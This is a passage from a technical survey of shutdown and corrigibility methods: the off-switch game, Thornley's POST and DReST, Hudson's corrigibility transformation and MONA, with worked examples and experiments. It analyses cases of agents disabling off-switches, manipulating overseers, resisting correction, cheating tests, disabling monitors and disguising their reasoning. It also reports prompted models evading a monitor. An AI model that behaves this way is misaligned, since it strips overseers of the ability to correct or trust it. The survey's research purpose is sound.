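Designers cannot solve this by adding uncertainty. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This supports Thorstad's argument that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

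### Wrong beliefs and private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the true reward function is among those the robot considers possible. Soares and colleagues describe a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would want to know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the system is uncertain only about how to achieve it.

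In the ±1 example, a robot that assigns zero probability to the value −1 cannot learn from a shutdown request that the action is harmful. It can only conclude that the person has made a mistake. By the rule above, it will bypass anyone who has any chance of making a mistake.

Private information can have a similar effect without any error in reasoning. Suppose the robot's evidence makes it 95% sure that the action is good. The person cannot see this evidence, and her own leads her to the right decision 90% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.85 and acting is worth 0.9, so the robot acts. Hudson cites 2024 work by Garber and colleagues for the general point that a robot might not defer when information is partial.

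Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their model is limited because the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose a survey reveals U exactly but lowers the robot's return by 0.05. With q = 0.6, disabling the switch and running the survey is worth 0.55. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.5, so the robot disables the switch.

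"The Off-Switch Game" compares its result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs correctly. A trained system that does neither may not value the person's answer, even when the system is very uncertain about what the person wants.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

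In the off-switch game, the robot cannot change U. If it talks the person into approving a harmful action, the action is still worth −1. In the ±1 example, using a sales pitch that always wins approval would lower the robot's expected value from 0.6 to 0.2, because the person would no longer stop the harmful actions.

Suppose the designers instead give the robot a reward of 1 whenever the person approves. An honest question is still worth 0.6, but the pitch is worth 1. The robot has a reason to manipulate the person, because its reward depends on the answer and not on what the answer was supposed to reveal. Holtman warns that agents that learn from corrections may similarly manipulate people into removing restrictions that limit their scores.

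Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent's policy cannot affect its probability. They illustrate the opposite with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to concert guests who are old enough to drink, and that later serves drinks. The robot loses 1 if it asks a guest for identification or if a spot check, which covers 1% of guests, finds that it made a mistake. It later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It earns about 0.5 per guest if it judges guests by appearance, and 0.99 per guest if it gives everyone a wristband.

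They fix this by basing the drinks reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot's actions can't change that, and they prove that it then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. The designers need a suitable default policy and a model for working out what would have happened under it. For shutdown, the default policy would have to be a way of asking people that doesn't influence their answer, which is much harder to specify than an identity check.

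### From one reward to a belief over rewards

Compensation adds a term to a given reward, so it is a reward translation in the ordinary sense, although the added term depends on what the agent expects as well as on what happens. The off-switch game replaces the reward with a belief about which reward is right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this belief by treating the utility function as a random variable.

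If the agent can never learn more about its reward, it behaves exactly as if it had the average of the possible rewards, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. In the ±1 example, the average is 0.2, so the agent acts. Its belief about the reward changes its behaviour only if it also has a model of how people's requests depend on what they want.

The original reward contains neither the belief nor the model, so the designers have to supply both. They also have to build an agent that aims at a person's utility, which Hudson describes as a difficult open problem. The off-switch game is therefore a translation only in a wide sense, since it replaces the stated task with finding out and doing what a person wants.

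The table scores both methods on the six tests for a translation.

| Test | Compensation | Uncertainty about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to prevent shutdown, including by refusing | Passes in the corridor if a shutdown goal takes over after a request; can fail if the agent links requests to good news or if requests leave it worse off | Passes while the person is less likely to err than the agent, and the agent has no better source of information |
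| No incentive to cause shutdown | Can fail if the agent can link the button to bad news | Passes, because switching itself off is never better than asking a reliable person |
| Little lost performance | Passes in the corridor, but the agent ignores the risk of shutdown in its plans | Loses time by asking, and loses more if designers add uncertainty |
| No need to list every way of resisting | Passes | Passes, because every way of resisting loses the same information |
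| Computable | Needs the agent's own estimate of what carrying on is worth | Needs a prior that includes the truth and a model of how people decide |
| Passed on to agents it creates | Fails in the version by Soares and colleagues; Holtman claims a solution | Passes only if the information is worth more than the trouble of passing on the switch |

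## Caring only about outcomes of equal length

Compensation has to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training an agent that does not compare the two. He calls the course of events up to shutdown a trajectory, and the number of steps before shutdown its length. The agent should satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

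- It prefers some trajectories to others of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and has no preference between them if it chooses at random.

In the four-endings example, the agent never shuts down in A, B or C, so these count as the same length, while D is shorter. An agent that satisfies POST picks at random between D and the hub, whatever their rewards. If it enters the hub, it moves on to the best of A, B and C.

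### A gap instead of a tie

Thornley's earlier conclusion, that a useful agent will usually try to influence its shutdown button, applies only to agents with complete preferences. In his example of an agent that discovers facts, an agent with complete preferences prefers one run to the other in most pairs of a short run and a long one. A POST agent has no preference in any of these pairs, but it always prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long.

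This is possible because an agent can lack a preference between two options without ranking them equally. If it ranks them equally, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between them, it may still have no preference after the improvement. Here, the agent has no preference between a short run with two facts and a long run with three, and it still has none if the short run yields three. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give both short runs the same number as the long run, and therefore the same number as each other, although the agent prefers the short run with three facts to the one with two.

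The designers therefore don't need to calculate a balancing figure. If the corridor's target turns out to be worth 3 instead of 1, the agent still has no preference between a run that ends early and one that reaches the target.

### From random choice to a firm one

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between outcomes that are guaranteed. Whichever action it considers, it should assign every length at least a tiny probability, because no later evidence could correct a probability of zero. Its options are then lotteries over the same set of lengths, and it can have preferences between such lotteries.

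To work out these preferences, Thornley adds the condition that an agent will not pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if a spinning wheel decides the flavour of your free ice cream and you have no preference between the flavours, you will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to teach agents the same restraint, since paying to shift probability between outcomes the user regards as equally good wastes the user's money.

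An agent with no preference between lengths will therefore not give up anything to make its run longer or shorter. Thornley calls such an agent neutral. We compare two options one length at a time. If the first is at least as good for every length and better for some length, a neutral agent always chooses it, no matter how likely each option makes each length.

Suppose the corridor agent cannot refuse a request, a request can come only during the first step, and pressing the button cuts the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.01.

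| Course of action | Return if shutdown comes in the first step | Return if it does not | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go direct | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Press the button first | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximises expected reward presses the button, but a neutral agent skips it and goes direct, because that is better if the run is long and no worse if it is short. The button's only advantage is that it makes a long run more likely, which a neutral agent ignores.

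The argument requires that resisting shutdown make the agent at least slightly less effective at pursuing its goal. If it didn't, refusing and accepting a request would be equally good for every length, and the agent might do either. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare, because resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal. He accepts that a neutral agent might block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. To deal with this, he proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

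A harder exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip in a short run and three in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short run but expects to make ten in a long one, because successful resistance would show that it is powerful. Neither option is better at both lengths, so neutrality does not rule out resistance. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt. In his example, such an attempt raises the probability of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

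### Planning for a future that will probably not come

Comparing lengths one at a time also leaves investments undecided, since they lose something in short runs and gain something in long ones. Thornley derives a stronger rule for these cases. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X given that the run has length l. The agent chooses the option with the highest total

u₁(X) + u₂(X) + u₃(X) + …

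over the possible lengths, ignoring how probable X makes each length. Designers can choose how heavily each length counts. The agent then behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die.

Suppose an agent can earn 1 now, or invest and earn nothing now and 3 at the next step if it is still on. With equal weights on being off and being on at the next step, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3. Investing is sensible if the agent will very probably still be on.

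But suppose someone has just ordered a shutdown, and the agent has one chance in 1,000 of surviving it. Investing is now worth 0.003 on average, yet the agent still invests because the weights have not changed. This illustrates Hudson's objection that the method treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. He thinks this can lower performance and does not ensure corrigibility. Designers can give long runs less weight, but a weight that suits an agent after a shutdown command will make it short-sighted before one. The agent still will not give up reward to improve its one chance in 1,000, but it may use its last step to prepare for a future it will almost certainly not have, when it should be shutting down safely.

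Thornley's neutral agent handles one case better than a compensated agent, which acts as if nobody will press its button. In the example of the worn shutdown cable, the scores with and without a shutdown request add up to 0.89 if the agent replaces the cable and −99.1 if it doesn't. The neutral agent therefore replaces the cable, provided its utility for short runs counts the runaway machinery as a loss.

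### A reward that depends on earlier episodes

An agent that maximises an ordinary reward has complete preferences, so designers cannot produce POST by choosing a different number for each state. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward that also depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes. Their method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has four steps:

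1. Run a group of episodes in the same environment, without letting the agent observe which episode it is in.
2. Divide the ordinary reward in each episode by m, the most the agent could have earned in a run of that length.
3. Multiply the result by λ^(N − (i − 1)/k). Here i is the episode's position in the group, N is the number of earlier episodes in the group with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
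4. Train the agent to maximise the total over the group.

Suppose a group has three episodes, the agent can make each one long or short, and λ is 0.9. The table assumes that the agent always earns the most it can for the length it chooses. Swapping "long" and "short" throughout a row doesn't change the total.

| Lengths chosen | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long, long | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
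| Long, long, short | 1 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 3.06 |
| Long, short, long | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 3.05 |
| Long, short, short | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 3.05 |

An agent that remembered the earlier episodes could base its choices on them. Without that memory, it can only choose the long run with a fixed probability. The average total is 2.85 if that probability is 1, 2.95 if it is 0.8 and 3.00 if it is 0.5, so an even mixture is best. The agent is still rewarded for doing well within each length, because earning half of what is available halves its reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any group of more than one episode, every optimal policy mixes evenly between the lengths and earns the maximum within each length.

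### The gridworld experiments

Thornley and colleagues define two scores to measure how close an agent comes to this ideal. Let C be the discounted value of the coins the agent collects and L the length of its run.

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (the highest possible E[C | L = l])

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Both sums run over the possible lengths. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, about 0.72 if it chooses one of them 80% of the time, and 1 if it chooses each equally often. The Neutrality score measures how random this choice is in training, whereas an agent is neutral in the earlier sense if it will not give up anything to change the length of its run.

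In their main gridworld, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only in an eight-step episode. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the total value of the coins collected. Both groups used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, for 131,072 episodes. Standard versions of value-based algorithms such as Q-learning would not work because they cannot learn to choose at random.

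| Average after training | Default reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Usefulness | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The default agents nearly always pressed the button and collected the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 in long runs and the coin worth 2 in short ones. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents did, so DReST required little extra training.

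On real tasks, designers will seldom know m, the most an agent could earn in a given time. Thornley and colleagues repeated the training without dividing by m, in a gridworld where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, though an agent that scores 0.5 can still choose one length 89% of the time.

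The gridworlds had no chance events, so they could not show whether an agent that chooses randomly between run lengths in training will refuse to give up reward for a longer run when outcomes are uncertain. Thornley and colleagues argue that it will refuse, but call their argument somewhat speculative. They compare an agent that did not refuse to someone who freely chooses to decide by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it.

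*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural networks, using deep reinforcement learning agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports that both Neutrality and Usefulness generalised. In tests unlike the training, DReST roughly halved the probability of influencing shutdown and nearly eliminated the cases where such influence was most likely. These results support the step from mixing to making no sacrifice to influence shutdown, but they fall well short of the theory's prediction that a neutral agent will never make one.

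### What Usefulness leaves out

A perfect DReST agent in the main gridworld collects coins worth 2.5 on average, before discounting, while an agent that always presses the button collects 3. Both score 1 for Usefulness, because the score is calculated by comparing each run only with others of the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, because if they had scored agents by the average value of their coins, only an agent that always chose the longer run could have achieved the best score.

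Thorstad argues that the definition hides a serious loss of performance. However many coins a long run offers, a DReST agent still chooses it only half the time, so its loss can grow without limit. An agent that mixes evenly between two lengths can lose at most half of the available coins, but with k lengths the share lost can approach (k − 1)/k.

He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off having kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. He says refusing is a mistake only because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and find the windscreen smashed. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake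 by its own standards. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's choice is still worse for users who want the long run.

Outside training, the loss takes a different form because a neutral agent makes firm choices between lotteries. Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes money for its user. Working earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100. Stealing earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of staying on.

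| Action | Total in a short run | Total in a long run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

The agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more for either length. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but points out that the agent will then let people shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. They can do the same for other reckless behaviour. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but it helps only with mistakes that people notice and survive, and each new kind of mistake needs its own correction. Retraining also does not restore the agent's concern for staying on when its work depends on that.

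The indifference covers only shutdown. Thornley suggests measuring length up to a specific shutdown signal, so that being hit by a car does not count as shortening a robot's run. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot expects a shutdown at step 5 whatever it does. Crossing a busy road at once gives it an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, an average of 2. Waiting gives it 3 for certain, so it waits.

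### Exploiting the gaps

A standard worry about agents with incomplete preferences is that they can be exploited. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a long run with three facts. Someone offers it a short run with three facts in exchange, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. It may then trade the short run for a long run with two facts for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with a run of the original length but one fewer fact.

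Thornley's theory limits this problem to choices between outcomes that are certain. The stronger rule gives every lottery over the same lengths a total score, so a deployed agent's preferences among its real options are complete. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

Another remaining weakness resembles the coin trick that defeated compensation. Suppose an agent will earn 2 whatever happens and is waiting for news that is equally likely to be good or bad. After bad news, it has a long run and earns nothing more. After good news, it would earn 3 more in a long run, but four times out of five people shut it down before it can. Most long runs therefore follow bad news, and the average over all long runs is 2.5. If the agent builds a robot before the news arrives that cuts the chance of shutdown after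 good news to one in five, that average rises to 3.33. Short runs are worth 2 either way, so the agent builds the robot.

If building the robot lowers the reward by 1 in every run, a neutral agent with equal weights does not build it. Thornley expects such commitments to require giving up a lot of reward, and expects an agent that makes one to choose the way that gives up the least, which people would probably notice. In this example, though, the robot is worth building whenever it lowers the reward by less than about 0.42. More capable agents may well find robots that lower it by less.

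The same behaviour violates Independence, the principle that mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportion should not reverse a preference between them. Thornley acknowledges that an agent could be exploited for this and might change its own preferences to prevent it. He replies that changing them would probably be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice.

### Which rewards DReST can translate

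DReST can apply its discount to any ordinary reward, but it works only if every run has a clear length and the agent can earn something in each run. In the corridor, an agent that shuts down in the first step cannot earn anything, so m, the most it could have earned, is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The designers would first have to make some reward available in a run that short. DReST also cannot preserve a reward for simply staying on, because if the agent earns 1 for every step it is on, dividing by m gives runs of every length the same total.

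The designers also have to decide what ends a run. If they measure length up to the shutdown signal, as Thornley suggests, reward for the task must stop there. Otherwise, the corridor agent would refuse a request, because refusing would still earn it 0.9, while accepting would earn it 0 in a run of the same length.

DReST therefore rewrites the training procedure more than the reward function. It keeps the original ranking of runs of equal length and discards every comparison between runs of different lengths.

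| Test | Result for POST and DReST |
|---|---|
| No incentive to prevent shutdown, including by refusing | Passes if resisting has a cost; can fail if the agent treats survival as evidence of power or can link shutdown to news |
| No incentive to cause shutdown | Passes if causing it has a cost, with the same exception for news; the agent may still provoke shutdown through reckless behaviour |
| Little lost performance | Passes within each length; can fail badly if the task depends on staying on |
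| No need to list every way of resisting | Passes, because the agent ignores changes in the probability of each length, however they come about |
| Computable | Needs a clear length, some reward within reach at every length and a rough estimate of the most the agent could earn |
| Passed on to agents it creates | Exact copies are neutral too; Thornley expects agents to prefer copying to training new agents, but nothing guarantees it |

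## Scoring each action as if shutdown could not happen

Hudson's corrigibility transformation scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse every request to shut down or change its goal, then adds a small bonus for accepting such requests. Unlike a POST agent, which never compares a short run with a long one, the transformed agent can compare all its options. Because the method turns one goal, meaning a reward function and a discount factor, into another, it is the most direct answer so far to Skalse's question about translating rewards.

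### The procedure

The transformation has five steps.

1. Give the agent a way to refuse requests that costs it nothing. Along with each ordinary action a, such as walking to the target, the agent chooses whether to refuse requests (a₀) or accept them (a₁).
2. Set the discount factor to 0.
3. Reward each action with Q(s, a₀), the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused requests. The agent gets this reward whether it refuses or not.
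4. Add a constant bonus δ, of any size above 0, if the agent accepts.
5. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen its action but before it carries the action out.

The new reward for accepting is therefore R_C = Q(s, a₀) + δ. In the corridor, the agent has four options.

| Option | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct and refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Go direct and accept | 0.45 | 0.9 + δ |
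| Press the button first and refuse | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Press the button first and accept | 0.81 | 0.81 + δ |

The agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks. The bonus δ is the same for both routes, so unlike a fixed reward for each shutdown, it doesn't have to match the value of carrying on. The agent also gets δ whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

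### Why each step is needed

Leaving out any one of the steps brings back a reason to resist, or at least removes the reason to comply.

| Step left out | Resulting scores in the corridor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A real way to refuse | Direct 0.45 + δ, button first 0.81 + δ | Presses the button |
| Discount factor of 0 (0.9 instead) | Direct 0.9 + δ, button first 1.62 + 1.9δ | Presses the button, or never finishes |
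| Scoring acceptance as if the agent refused | Direct and refuse 0.9, button first 0.81 + δ, direct and accept 0.45 + δ | Refuses, or presses the button if δ is above 0.09 |
| The bonus δ | Direct and refuse 0.9, direct and accept 0.9 | Either |
| Paying before the action | Depends on the agent's value estimates after the action | May tamper with those estimates |

The agent must be able to refuse a shutdown request because Q(s, a₀) predicts what would happen if it refused. If designers make the request cut the power directly, refusing changes nothing and the direct route is again worth 0.45. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson's less technical account, suggests replacing the shutdown button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

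Refusal also has to be reliable. If it works with probability r, and p is again the chance of a request, the direct route beats the detour only when

r > 1 − (1 − γ)/p,

where γ is the original discount factor. This is the same threshold as for the fixed bonus, so with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, refusal must work more than 80% of the time. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests a remedy, which is to predict the reward on the condition that the refusal succeeds.

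The discount factor must be 0 because the new reward is itself a value, which already includes later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would collect 0.81 for going to the button and another 0.81, after discounting, for walking on to the target. It would collect even more by waiting forever, since waiting gives a reward of 0.81 at every step, for a discounted total of 8.1. Marklund and colleagues found the same failure with learned reward functions in which means are rewarded as if they were ends. A myopic agent avoids this failure because it compares only the scores of its current options.

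The agent needs to receive its reward before its action takes effect, because the action could change the agent itself. If the reward came afterwards, the agent could rewrite its value estimates to give every action an enormous score. Giving the reward first prevents such a change from affecting the only reward the agent is designed to maximize.

### What the agent does and doesn't plan for

Compensation failed when the agent treated an unpressed button as evidence of a good outcome, which gave it a reason to build an arm that pressed the button after a bad one. The transformed agent gains nothing from the arm because it treats refusing a shutdown request as its own action rather than as evidence about the outcome. A coin that pays 10 for heads and 0 for tails is therefore worth 5 to it with or without the arm.

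The remedy for unreliable refusal brings back a little of this problem. If refusals work 99% of the time, and the prediction is conditional on no request having taken effect, heads becomes slightly more likely than tails. The gamble is then worth 5.025, and the agent builds the arm if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.025.

Both methods fail on the worn cable. Replacing it lowers the original return by 0.01 and makes no difference if the agent refuses to shut down, so the transformed agent does not replace it. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation does not make an agent keep people informed or ensure that shutdown is harmless, and suggests building these aims into the original goal.

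The agent also ignores the risk of shutdown when it plans its work. In the earlier example, it can earn 1 now or invest to earn 3 at the next step, with a 90% chance that someone will ask it to shut down in between. With an original discount factor of 0.9, investing would be worth 2.7 if the agent refused the request, and the agent uses that value to choose, so it invests. But it will accept the request, so investing is worth only 0.27 on average.

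This neglect follows from the persistence test Hudson uses to define corrigibility. An agent that took the 1 because it expected the request would switch to investing if its goal were guaranteed to persist, so it would fail the test.

### What the theorem guarantees

One of the two parts of Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is basic, meaning that its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. This holds because the new reward uses only the value of refusing every change to the goal. An agent that refuses every change keeps its goal anyway, so a guarantee that it will keep its goal cannot alter which action scores best.

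The other part, about performance, also assumes Condition 1, which requires the rest of the world to respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever goal the agent has. Under this condition, the transformed agent takes the same ordinary actions as an agent that has the original goal and can refuse requests, and it gets the same expected reward up to the first request.

"No cost to performance" therefore means that performance doesn't drop until someone makes a request. In the corridor, the transformed agent still earns only 0.45 on average, because it accepts the requests.

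Condition 1 can fail in either direction. Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction, which would help the agent. But they might also interrupt it more often, since they know it will comply.

In the revised paper, Hudson adds that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance on the original task. The proof measures performance in a world where requests have no effect, so it does not cover losses like the one in the investment example.

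### Interruptions, self-modification and new agents

The transformed goal gives the agent no reason to stop people from overriding an action already under way, because the reward doesn't depend on how the action turns out. Hudson also proves a converse, that under a further condition on the environment, any goal that rewards an agent for the actual consequences of its actions gives it a reason to resist some overrides. Designers who want an agent that accepts every override in such an environment therefore have to base its reward on predicted consequences.

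A related theorem covers agents that learn the wrong goal. Training usually uses one reward function, so it doesn't determine how the agent values situations in which it has a different one. An agent might learn to value high reward for its own sake and switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. Hudson proves that a transformed agent has no incentive to switch if it learned the right rewards for situations in which its goal stays the same. This is again because the agent receives its reward early.

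Actions that create new agents need a longer scoring procedure. Suppose an agent can build one of two helpers. The first ignores shutdown requests and would earn 0.9. The second accepts them, and people would shut it down half the time, which would reduce its expected return to 0.45. It would also take more training, which would subtract another 0.05 and leave 0.4. An agent that cared only about the task would build the first helper, and designers would need a penalty above 0.5 to stop it.

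Hudson reduces the gap by letting the agent refuse requests on behalf of every agent it creates, directly or indirectly. A change to any of them then needs the approval of all its predecessors. If the agent's score assumes that it refuses all such requests, the helper that accepts requests is worth 0.85, and the penalty only has to outweigh a difference of 0.05. A smaller gap also gives the agent less reason to look for something that works like a forbidden helper but falls outside the designers' definition.

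This extension assumes that designers know which actions create new agents. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* doubts that anyone can define an agent comprehensively, and hopes that trained systems will learn to recognise the cases that matter. Implementing the chain of vetoes would be a separate engineering problem.

### The gridworld experiments

Hudson first tested the method in a gridworld with two tiles on the way to a goal. Each tile triggered a shutdown with probability 0.9. One was a designated channel, whose requests the agent could refuse, and the other was undesignated. Each tile had its own button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one working and accept its requests.

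The agents were small neural networks. They trained on 512 episodes in which they always refused shutdown, then on 1,024 episodes of reinforcement learning. The reward for reaching the goal was 32, and δ was 8. The table shows the share of 64 training runs that produced each behaviour when the undesignated tile was already off.

| Version of the agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
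|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Unable to refuse | 1.6% | 0% | 79.7% | 70.3% |
| Bonus of 128 for each shutdown | 9.4% | 82.8% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Bonus of 2 for each shutdown | 7.8% | 84.4% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 85.9% | 0% | 89.1% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every request. When both tiles were on, 89.1% accepted a designated shutdown and the other 10.9% reached the goal, so none stopped at the undesignated tile. When the designated tile was off, they always reached the goal. As expected from the corridor example, the agents that could not refuse mostly took the detour to the button.

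The experiment is better evidence that the transformed reward is easy to learn than that large bonuses fail. An optimal agent would take the large bonus of 128, four times the reward for the goal, and would even keep stepping back onto the tile until it received a request. The trained agents mostly refused, probably because their early practice had taught them to and they therefore seldom discovered the bonus. The transformed agents, by contrast, received δ every time they chose to accept, even when no request came.

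In another gridworld, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, there was a 90% chance of a request to replace its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where 60% of the tiles held fruit, they picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits but only 0.3 supervised ones, although half of the unripe fruit was supervised.

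The transformed agents accepted an update in 97.7% of tests where fruit was plentiful and 95.0% where it was scarce. A large bonus worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96.4%, but only reached 74.4% where it was scarce. Agents with the ordinary reward accepted an update in about 5% of tests in both environments.

### A test on language models

The revised paper adds an experiment with prompts. Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests no correct program can pass, and told the models to cheat without getting caught by a monitor, another language model that read their reasoning. In two versions of the prompt, the models could switch the monitor off by writing to a settings file. One of these versions also told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it.

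| Model | Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | Disabled the monitor, transformed goal | Passed by cheating, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 93.8% |

The drop in the middle column is unsurprising, because the prompt told the models to leave the monitor on. More interestingly, Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning in 46.6% of its cheating attempts under the ordinary goal but in only 0.2% under the transformed one, since a model that acts as though nobody will be watching has no reason to hide its reasoning.

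This experiment shows that models can follow a description of the transformed goal, and that they then almost stop disguising their reasoning, even though every version of the prompt mentioned that disguising it could help them avoid detection. It doesn't test the reward, since no model was trained on it.

### Other rewards that ignore part of the future

Three earlier methods also change what an agent counts when it compares actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that might rewrite their own reward functions. In its example, a robot earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. An ordinary agent that could edit the program that calculates its reward so that each rock earned 100 would do so and collect rocks.

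Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. If it edited that function to reward rocks, it would go on to collect rocks, which its current function counts as losses, so it has no reason to make the edit. But if it takes future changes into account, it will also resist people who try to change the function because they have decided they want rocks after all. The corrigibility transformation also scores actions by the current goal, but it removes this motive by scoring them as if no change will take effect.

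*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way for designers to choose which of an action's effects count toward the agent's score. The designers name a default action and a "delicate" variable that the agent should not try to control. The score then counts only effects that travel through permitted causal paths, and it is calculated as if the delicate variable behaved as it would have under the default action.

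In the corridor, the delicate variable is whether the agent shuts down, and the default is to take the direct route and accept requests. Every option is then scored with the same 50% chance of shutdown. The direct route scores 0.45 and the detour 0.405, so the agent leaves the button alone. Refusing and accepting a request score the same, but a bonus like δ could break the tie.

Unlike the transformed agent, this one takes the risk of shutdown into account. In the investment example, it scores investing at 0.27 and taking the money now at 1, so it does the latter. It would count as incorrigible under the persistence test, because a guarantee against shutdown would change its choice. But it does nothing to avoid shutdown, so the test is stricter than necessary in this respect.

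The drawback is that designers have to know the causal structure and choose the right variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Removing the path therefore rules out deliberate interference, but the agent can still affect the delicate variable by accident.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", combines a discount factor of 0 with human foresight. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward for that step plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The estimate must not depend on the action's actual outcome.

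MONA is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways the overseer wouldn't want and may not notice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them. They tested the method in three environments.

| Environment | Undesired plan under ordinary training | Intended behaviour |
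|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests, then a program that must pass them | Write correct but trivial tests, so that almost any program passes | Write varied tests that capture the problem |
| A language model rewrites a loan application, then decides on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the text to get past a monitor | Leave nationality out of the decision |
| A gridworld agent pushes blocks into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then score twice | Score once |

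Ordinary training produced the undesired plan in each case, and MONA did not. In the programming task, with ten training runs per method, MONA scored lower on the training reward but did better on high-quality tests the model had never seen. Noisy approval could still work well, but when approval depended on observed outcomes, the undesired plans could return even though the agent was myopic.

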